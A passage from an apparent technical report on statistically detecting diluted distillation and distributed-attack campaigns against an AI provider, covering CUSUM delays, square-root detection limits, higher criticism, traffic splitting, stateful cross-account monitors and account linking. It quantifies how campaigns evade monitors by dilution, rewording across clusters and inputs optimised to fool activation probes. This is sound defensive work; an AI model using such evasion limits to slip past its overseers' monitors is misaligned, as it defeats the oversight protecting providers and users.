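| 1% | 0.00007 | 37,500 | 375 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000007 | 3.75 million | 3,750 |

The last row would require about 28 trillion pairwise comparisons, so a provider would need one of the faster approximations. A better kernel can shrink all three windows, and *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines several kernels for this purpose. But the windows would still grow as 1/ρ². *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (2020) analyses a related kernel test at its detection limit, where the attack share is one divided by the square root of the combined sample size.

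Other tests face the same limit, because the evidence in each prompt also falls with the square of ρ. Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, shows that for a small enough ρ the Kullback–Leibler divergence is approximately

D ≈ (ρ²/2) × χ²(A, P)

χ² is the squared difference between the two densities, divided by the benign density and summed over all possible prompts. In the first section's example, where attack scores average 2 and benign scores average 0, χ² is e⁴ − 1, or about 54, so D is about 27ρ². The shift in the average score accounts for only 2ρ² of that.

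### How much gets through before the alarm

Suppose a CUSUM tests only for this shift in the average, is tuned to the shift's exact size, and has an average run length of one billion prompts. Lorden's formula divides the natural logarithm of the run length, 20.7, by 2ρ². The table compares its results with those of a more accurate formula.

| Attack share | Delay by Lorden's formula | Attack prompts sent by then | Delay by the accurate formula | Attack prompts sent by then |
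|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104,000 | 1,040 | 56,000 | 560 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 million | 10,400 | 3.3 million | 3,300 |
| 0.01% | 1.04 billion | not valid | 111 million | 11,100 |
| 0.001% | 104 billion | not valid | 680 million | 6,800 |

At a 0.01% share, Lorden's delay exceeds the average run length. That is impossible, since the detector would on average have raised a false alarm by then. The accurate figures come from two equations in Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*:

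average run length = (2/δ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

delay = (2/δ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

Here δ is the shift in the average, 2ρ in this example, and h is the alarm threshold. You solve the first equation for h and put the result into the second. The equations are exact for a signal measured continuously. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proved that they also hold for separate, normally distributed observations in the limit where the shift shrinks as the run length grows.

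Lorden's formula overestimates the delay for weak signals because it sets the threshold too high. A CUSUM set for a tiny shift moves so little with each prompt that it needs about 1/D prompts to change noticeably, so it has far fewer chances to cross the threshold by accident than there are prompts. The delay is closer to log(average run length × D)/D.

On a service with 100 million prompts a day, the accurate delays are 48 seconds when the attack makes up 1% of traffic, 48 minutes at 0.1% and 27 hours at 0.01%. An attacker who drops from 1% to 0.1% can send six times as many prompts before the alarm, but sending them takes 59 times as long. These times assume that benign scores never drift, which the previous section showed to be unrealistic.

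An alarm is also weaker evidence of an attack when the campaign makes up a smaller share of traffic. At 0.01%, alarms come about nine times as often as they would without a campaign, so an alarm is still some evidence of an attack. At 0.001%, they come only 1.5 times as often, and analysts would have little reason to treat one differently from a false alarm.

In this example, the average number of attack prompts before the first alarm never exceeds about 12,000, whatever the campaign's share of traffic. But the campaign can continue after that alarm if analysts find nothing and reset the detector. Ramtin and colleagues also show that the maximum grows with the square root of the average run length between false alarms. Making false alarms rarer therefore delays detection of a slow campaign more than that of a strong one. At a 0.01% share, making false alarms ten times rarer almost doubles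 the delay, from 111 million total prompts to 217 million.

### The square-root law

Radio engineers have studied the same problem from the sender's side, asking how much someone can transmit without an observer noticing. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* that this amount grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel.

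Their proof starts from the observer's two error rates, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a transmission. Someone who guesses without looking has error rates that add up to 1. For n observations, even the best possible test has a total of at least

1 − √(nD/2)

D is proportional to the square of the signal's power. If the sender reduces the power in proportion to 1/√n, nD stays constant and the observer does little better than guessing. The total amount sent is then proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n. A sender who tries to send much more than this will eventually be detected or fail to get the message through.

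For a campaign, the attack share takes the place of signal power. In the running example, if a campaign sends 270 prompts in a day's traffic of 100 million, any test of the scores has error rates that add up to at least 0.9. Over a year, the corresponding limit is about 5,200 prompts, or 14 a day, since the limit grows only 19-fold when traffic grows 365-fold. A provider that keeps its evidence for longer can therefore detect a lower daily rate. Testing full activations instead of scores could lower these limits further.

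*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applies the law to real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. About 1.5% of the prompts in these conversations were useful for teaching another model maths. An attacker who sends 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks could include about 290 such prompts without exceeding the normal share. The bound allows only about 51 more, assuming the provider knows which accounts to watch.

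The law also assumes that the observer knows the background exactly. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes cases in which uncertainty about the noise lets the hidden amount grow in proportion to n. Similarly, the daily drift described in the previous section can hide a campaign that makes up about 0.5% of pooled traffic, however large the service is.

A campaign of that size could still be detected on a day when the benign average happens to be high, because it could push the total over the threshold. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) criticises analyses that assume the worst possible noise for the observer, because they overstate how well the sender is hidden.

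### Rare but extreme prompts

A small campaign is much easier to find if its prompts have scores that benign prompts almost never reach. If 1,000 attack prompts among 100 million prompts score 5 on average, they raise the overall average by only half a standard error. But about 500 of them score above 5, compared with about 29 benign prompts, so the number of prompts above 5 rises by more than 90 times its chance variation. If 50,000 attack prompts scored 0.1 on average instead, they would raise the overall average by the same amount but add almost nothing to the number above 5.

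The provider doesn't know which threshold will work best. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) solves this by trying many thresholds. The term "higher criticism" comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results in 250 tests, even though chance alone would be expected to produce 12.5 at the 5% level.

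The method first converts each score into a p-value, the probability that a benign prompt would score at least that high. With F(t) for the fraction of N prompts with a p-value of t or less, it calculates

HC = max over t of √N × [F(t) − t] / √[t(1 − t)]

This is the excess number of flags divided by its chance variation, at the threshold that makes this ratio largest. In the first section's example, the maximum is about 44, at a score of around 3.4, compared with a shift of 20 standard errors in the average score. The best threshold is well above the average attack score of 2 because benign prompts become rare faster than attack prompts as the score rises.

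Donoho and Jin also worked out when detection is possible at all. They write the attack share as N to the power −β and the average attack score as √(2r log N). For very large N, detection is possible only if

- r > β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

Higher criticism works everywhere above this boundary and doesn't require an estimate of the share of attack prompts or their average score. Using the highest single score works equally well only when β is at least ¾, which means at most 100 attack prompts in 100 million. When there are between 100 and 10,000 attack prompts, counting prompts in the tail can find campaigns that tests based on the highest score or the average would miss.

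These limits are too optimistic for real sample sizes. For 1,000 attack prompts in 100 million, the detection boundary is an average attack score of about 2.1. At that score, the campaign would raise the number of prompts scoring above 4 by only about half its standard deviation. Donoho and Jin warn that detection close to the boundary can require enormous samples. They also recommend ignoring p-values below 1/N, because a single outlier can otherwise dominate the result.

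Evidence from the tail also speeds up sequential detection. When attacks make up 0.1% of prompts, a CUSUM that uses the full likelihood ratio gets about ten times as much evidence per prompt as one that tracks only the average. By the same approximation as before, it would detect the campaign after roughly 400,000 prompts instead of 3.3 million, and about 400 attack prompts would get through instead of 3,300.

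Higher criticism requires the provider to know very accurately how often benign prompts reach extreme scores. If the standard deviation of benign scores rose by 1%, the number of them above 4 would rise by 18%, or ten times its chance variation. The method also requires a single number per prompt, so the provider would first have to reduce each prompt's activations to a probe score or a distance. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether higher criticism can be made optimal for data with many dimensions, such as raw activations.

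### A test on real chat traffic

Khilar measured how detection declines with dilution by adding simulated distillation campaigns to WildChat conversations. The detectors used sentence embeddings rather than activations and treated each IP address as an account. Each campaign used 50 accounts, and each account sent about as many prompts as an ordinary account.

In the main test, the attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of each group examined. Three detectors that look for accounts with unusually similar prompts caught campaigns built from a public maths dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in just under 2% of weeks. In an earlier experiment, the MMD test from Liu and colleagues caught 60% of such campaigns. It also raised false alarms in 11.6% of benign weeks, although Khilar had set it for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

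When the attacker controlled 2.5% of accounts or fewer, no detector combined good detection with an acceptable false alarm rate. In one series of tests, detection fell from 100% to zero as the attacker's share fell from 20% to 0.5%. The attacker's 50 accounts would still have crossed the threshold if scored together as a group, but the detector failed to pick them out as the number of other accounts grew. The 1/ρ² rule does not describe this problem.

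Khilar argues that the main obstacle is benign coordination, such as students doing the same homework or company scripts built on one template. To be detected, a campaign has to stand out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. By one measure, this coordination roughly doubled between two periods of the same collection, so a provider would have to keep measuring it on its own traffic.

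When a campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the detectors' thresholds, the success rate of the most robust detector fell from 98% to 32%, and the rates of the other two fell to 2% or less.

### Which harms need volume

Delay hinders an attacker most when the harm depends on volume. An attacker who kept to 0.01% of the fictitious service's traffic would need more than four years to collect the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, and by then the copied model would be badly out of date. A slow campaign also has to keep its accounts open for longer, which gives the provider more time to find them through payment or network data.

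Limiting volume can limit the harm even if the provider never identifies the whole campaign. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. But the harm may not fall as much. Khilar trained a small model on answers to maths questions and tested it on school-level problems.

| Questions used for training | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
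|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 3,000 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 15.9 |

In this test, cutting the data by 90% still left almost half of the gain. A different model, which already had the skill and only had to learn the answer format, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more than that from 900, so even a large reduction in volume would probably not have prevented its gain.

Khilar also found that campaigns that evaded every detector gave the small model at most 42% of the gain from a detectable campaign with the same number of queries. This result comes from one small model, one benchmark and two runs. Evasion reduced the gain because there was a shortage of prompts that were both useful and similar to those of real users. A company that relays its own customers' requests, as Moonshot did, has no such shortage. If its traffic has the same distribution as ordinary traffic, no test on the prompts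 alone can separate the two. Khilar did not simulate relays, so how closely relayed traffic matches ordinary traffic is still unknown.

Other harms need only a few requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies attackers who divide one hacking task into parts that look harmless and give each part to an AI agent on a different account. Suppose such a task took 50 requests. Even with an average score of 2, they would move the fictitious service's daily average by only a hundredth of a standard error. To catch the task, the provider has to link the requests to each other, which is a different problem from detecting a shift in overall traffic.

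Pooled tests can't catch a single dangerous request like the one in the orthopoxvirus case, so the provider has to judge each request before or while the model responds. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) develops activation probes for this. The probes do not yet cover help with biological weapons, and the researchers say that extending them would require suitable training data, clear policies and separate evaluations. Attackers can also optimise inputs to look benign to an activation detector. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught only 65% of attacks selected for low probe scores.

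## Splitting the traffic and linking accounts

The campaign that made up 0.01% of the fictitious service's traffic took 27 hours to detect because benign prompts outnumbered its own by about 10,000 to one. The provider can't change that ratio for the whole service, but it can look for parts of the traffic where the campaign makes up a larger share. To do this, it groups prompts by customer type, region, topic or position in activation space, and runs a separate detector on each group.

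Suppose the provider divides its 100 million daily prompts into 10,000 equal groups, and the campaign's 10,000 prompts are spread evenly over ten of them. Attack prompts then make up 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts in each of those ten groups, or 10%, so each group's average score rises by 0.2 instead of 0.0002. By Lorden's formula, a CUSUM detects this after about 1,000 prompts per group, or 2.5 hours. The more accurate formula gives 790 prompts per group, or just under two hours. By then, about 790 attack prompts have gotten through across the ten groups, compared with 11,100 without the split.

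### When splitting helps

The gain depends on how many groups the campaign reaches. With G equal groups and a campaign spread evenly over g of them, one day of traffic shifts the average score of an affected group by

z = ρ × μ × √N × (√G / g)

standard errors. Without the term in brackets, this is the formula for the whole service. With 10,000 groups, √G is 100, so the shift is clearer than in the undivided traffic only if the campaign stays within fewer than 100 groups.

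| Groups containing the campaign | Attack share there | Shift in a day's average (standard errors) | Mean delay in an affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20 | 2 hours |
| 100 | 1% | 2 | 5.6 days |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 11 months |
| Undivided service | 0.01% | 2 | 27 hours |

The first alarm among 100 affected groups would come sooner than the average one, but still after about two days, so the provider should also keep a detector on the whole service. If the group detectors and the whole-service detector each get half of the allowed false alarms, detection takes about 4% longer for the ten-group campaign and 27% longer for the undivided traffic.

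Splitting can also keep harmless drift from hiding a campaign. If a news story raises every group's average by 0.01, the campaign's shift of 0.2 in one group still stands out, although the same drift would hide it in the pooled average. But groups also change individually, and those changes largely cancel in the total. If 10,000 groups drifted independently, each could vary by one standard deviation from day to day while the overall average varied by only 0.01. A group's normal variation would then hide a campaign that moved its average by 0.2.

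### Counting false alarms across groups

As with the 1,000 streams discussed earlier, if the provider counts false alarms per prompt, each of the 10,000 detectors can use the same threshold as a single detector would, because each sees only a small part of the traffic.

Studies of parallel data streams often count time in steps, with one observation from every stream at each step. Counted this way, more streams require a higher threshold. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) reports simulations of 100 streams over 400 steps, using detectors guaranteed to average at least 8,000 observations between false alarms. When nothing changed, 97% of the runs had a false alarm. This is consistent with counting by observation, since 400 steps of 100 streams are 40,000 observations, in which the guarantee allows up to five false alarms on average.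 Multiplying the threshold by 100 reduced the share of runs with a false alarm to 3%.

Overlapping groups increase the detection delay, because every prompt passes through several detectors. A provider that splits its traffic separately by region, customer type, topic and activation cluster runs four full sets of detectors. To keep the same total of false alarms, each set needs an average run length of four billion prompts, which raises the delay at a 10% attack share from 790 prompts to about 860. Ten attributes give 1,023 combinations to split by, and testing them all would raise the delay to about 1,140 prompts. The actual delays would be slightly shorter, because overlapping detectors often raise the same false alarm together.

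### Choosing the groups

A good grouping keeps a campaign's prompts together and is hard for the attacker to influence. Region and customer type are easy to record, but an attacker can route traffic through other countries or open different types of account. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's use of several account types made its operation harder to recognise as coordinated.

Topics and activation clusters depend on the request itself. The provider can divide a reference sample into clusters, fix their boundaries and assign each new prompt to the nearest cluster. Near-identical prompts then fall into one cluster, or a few neighbouring ones, whichever accounts send them. The number of prompts in each cluster also becomes a signal. In the example, the campaign raises an affected group's daily count from 9,000 to 10,000, an increase more than ten times the chance variation, even if all the campaign's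 prompts get benign scores. Such an increase could reveal the data-analyst campaign, but a popular new app could also cause one.

In practice, the groups will differ in size. If half the service's traffic falls into one coding cluster, a campaign of coding prompts is hardly easier to detect there than in the full traffic. A group with 50 prompts a day collects only 1,500 reference prompts in a month, too few to estimate the covariance of a 4,096-dimensional activation. One or two of those prompts would score above 3.09, too few to estimate how often benign prompts reach the tail. The provider can merge such small groups, or combine their estimates with those of a larger group of similar traffic, but merging dilutes the campaign again.

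Khilar's detectors worked only when the attacker held a large enough share of a group's accounts, so splitting the traffic is worthwhile if it raises that share enough.

### Combining evidence from many groups

Separate detectors waste some information when a campaign affects several groups, since each has to reach its threshold alone. Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed adding the CUSUM totals of all streams and raising an alarm when the sum is high. This requires no guess about which streams will change. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, point out that it also lets the streams change at different times. That would suit a campaign that opens its accounts gradually. But the sum includes chance variation from every unaffected stream, so detection can be slow when few streams change.

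Xie and Siegmund's remedy is to assume that only a small fraction p₀ of the streams has changed. For a stream with log-likelihood evidence ℓ of a change, they add

log(1 − p₀ + p₀eˡ)

to the total instead of ℓ, with negative evidence counted as zero. If p₀ is 0.1, evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16, while evidence of 6 contributes 3.7. Weak evidence from thousands of unaffected streams therefore adds little, and strong evidence from a few keeps most of its weight.

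*Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (Chan, 2015) develops a related weighting and tests it on 10,000 simulated streams. The affected streams shifted by one standard deviation, and every method averaged about 5,000 steps between false alarms. The table gives the mean delay in steps.

| Streams affected | Strongest single stream | Sum of CUSUMs | Weighted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
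| 1 | 32.7 | 246.5 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The row with ten affected streams matches the number of groups in the running example, but its shift of one standard deviation corresponds to an attack share of 50% rather than 10%. Weighting the evidence gave 28% faster detection than watching for the strongest stream. If that ratio held for weaker shifts, weighting would save the provider much less time than splitting the traffic did. Weighting matters more when the campaign reaches 100 groups or more. Chan also applied the weighting to ordinary CUSUM totals, which need only one stored number per stream, and that version took 16.7 steps with ten affected streams.

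An alarm based on combined evidence doesn't show which groups changed. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) applies higher criticism, the search over many thresholds described earlier, to one p-value per stream. After an alarm, the method also selects the streams most likely to have changed.

Reliably identifying which streams have changed takes more evidence than detecting that at least one has, because strong evidence from nine streams doesn't prove that a tenth has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported streams that haven't changed. Their procedure lowers the threshold for reporting a stream as more streams look suspicious. In their simulation, a stream needed a score of 800,000 to be reported alone, but only 80,000 to be reported with nine others. When half of the 100 streams shifted by half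 a standard deviation, the procedure identified 80% of the shifted streams after an average of 77 steps, compared with 112 for a fixed threshold.

All these experiments used artificial numbers rather than prompts. Like the earlier detectors, these methods also count a harmless change as a correct detection.

### A monitor that links requests across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026), Brown and colleagues tested a system that groups related requests as they arrive. The system clusters text embeddings, not activations. To simulate traffic, the researchers hid the divided hacking tasks mentioned in the previous section among benign conversations from public collections of coding and web-browsing work.

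For each request, a language model first reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then computes an embedding and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster. If none is similar enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest one, whose centre moves slightly towards the new embedding. Comparing a request with the cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

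The system stores each cluster's suspicious requests without duplicates. If the highest scores add up to more than a set threshold, or a single request scores high enough, a language model reviews the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse the new request. The reviewing model is instructed to count similar requests from different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. The delay is close to that of an ordinary monitor for about 99% of requests, because few need this review.

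Brown and colleagues compared this "stateful" monitor with a standard one that used the same scoring model but evaluated each conversation separately. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and defined the false positive rate as the share of benign conversations with at least one refusal.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
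|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive | 85% | 9.0% |

Linking requests helped by around ten percentage points at both levels of dilution. The researchers report that this advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large, although these figures don't clearly show it. Even with the larger background, attacks made up about 1% of conversations, which is a higher share than in a real service.

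The false positive rates are high, too. If the fictitious service handled 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 1.5% would mean refusals in 150,000 benign conversations. The rates are high partly because the test policy forbade all exploit exercises. The instructions to the reviewing model include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

The paper's text gives detection times only for the larger background. The more sensitive stateful setting had a detection time of 25.4 attacker steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68% of campaigns. Missed campaigns count as caught at the end, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than from catching the same ones earlier.

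Six people with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it and found two weaknesses. Rewording requests could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false positives. To address these problems, Brown and colleagues compared each request with several related clusters instead of one, and limited the evidence to the most suspicious requests after removing duplicates. The final monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks better than they had expected, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. The researchers say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

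Another drawback of pooling the highest scores is that a bigger cluster contains more extreme scores by chance. With the running example's benign scores, the ten highest among 10,000 prompts lie above about 3.1, and the ten highest among a million lie above about 4.3. A fixed threshold on their sum would therefore flag any cluster that grew large enough. Comparing each cluster with its own benign history, as the tests in earlier sections do, would correct for size. Nobody has yet published a test of pooling with this correction on activations.

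### Clio, an earlier offline system

In 2024, Anthropic was already clustering real conversations to find coordinated abuse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to summarise each conversation, then computes embeddings of the summaries and clusters them. A model then gives each cluster a title and description. On almost 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at those prices 10 million a day would have cost about $4,900.

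Clio works on a stored sample, so it can't refuse a request while a campaign is running. It also doesn't test whether a cluster is larger or denser than usual. An analyst looks through the clusters and decides which ones deserve attention.

Clio has still found campaigns in real traffic. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access. Clio compares meaning, so it grouped some prompts that a search for matching text would have missed. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many campaigns it missed, and they note that it cannot detect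 an isolated case of extreme misuse.

For research on general usage, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts and removes private details. Safety investigations skip some of these protections because investigators need to find small groups and trace them to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results. In the cases above, designated reviewers read the suspicious conversations before Anthropic took action.

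### From an alarm to the accounts behind it

An alarm from one of 10,000 groups narrows the search to that group's traffic, and the CUSUM's last reset gives a rough start time for the shift. Analysts can then look for the cause within the group, either with a test that returns a direction in activation space or by finding where new prompts are unusually dense.

If 10% of prompts come from the campaign, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Campaign prompts that look harmless are harder to recognise, so analysts should also read the prompts that rank highest along the suspicious direction, next to typical benign ones from the same group. Splitting the traffic makes this ranking far more reliable. Of the prompts that score above 3.09, 94% would belong to this campaign in an affected group, compared with only 1.4% in the undivided service.

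The provider can then score accounts instead of single prompts. Suppose every account in the group sends five prompts a day, so that 200 of its 2,000 accounts belong to the campaign. An average over five prompts varies much less than a single prompt's score, and only one benign account in a thousand would average above 1.38. Flagging the accounts above that threshold would catch about 183 of the 200, along with two benign ones. Doing the same across all 20 million accounts of the service would flag 20,000 benign ones, so the provider should search only groups where an alarm has gone off.

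Now suppose that 100 students in the group use a homework template that gets the same scores as the campaign. The search would flag about 92 of them, and they would make up a third of all flagged accounts. Collecting more prompts from each account would not help, because the students resemble the campaign by this measure.

The provider therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the content of the prompts. It can check whether the accounts share payment details, network addresses or software, whether the same person or script created them, and whether they are active at the same times. It can also check how they react to outside events. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's operation, for example, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. If 80% of the campaign's accounts and 2% of the students' accounts shared such features with the rest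 of the cluster, requiring evidence from both the prompts and the accounts would leave about 146 campaign accounts and two students.

Shared infrastructure can also be misleading. Everyone at a university may use the same few network addresses, and a company may pay for thousands of accounts with one card. The proxy network that mixed distillation with other customers' requests is a harder case, because those customers shared its infrastructure but may not have known about the campaign. The infrastructure identifies the reseller, so the provider needs the prompts to identify the campaign. If an account carries both kinds of traffic, banning it also cuts off the other customers.

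### Choosing a response

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a delay would cause. If analysts have only a statistical alarm, they can review more prompts or ask new accounts for further verification, neither of which requires the provider to decide who is guilty.

Rate limits work against campaigns that need many prompts from each account. A limit of 100 prompts per account per day would have cut Alibaba's peak traffic by almost 90%, but it would not have affected the reasoning-extraction campaign, which sent two prompts per user per day. Slowing a campaign spread that thinly requires a shared limit on the whole cluster, which also slows the innocent users in it.

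A provider can also refuse individual requests or pass them to a weaker model. In June, after criticism, Anthropic said it would tell users when it did either of these things because of national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A notice lets wrongly affected users object, but it also helps attackers learn which prompts trigger the defence.

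Bans stop the known accounts completely but do the most damage when they are wrong. Banning a whole network at once, as Anthropic tries to do, gives the operators less warning but takes longer to prepare. If the requests are dangerous in themselves, the provider can refuse them while it prepares the ban.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a figure of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. These totals cover all kinds of violations, and Anthropic doesn't say how many bans resulted from links between accounts.

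In the earlier period, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of those appealed. This rate doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because many innocent users may never appeal and a reviewer can reject a valid appeal. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form, after which staff can investigate why the account was disabled. A student banned for resembling a campaign would find it especially hard to contest the ban, because much of the evidence would be other people's prompts, which the provider can't show to the student.
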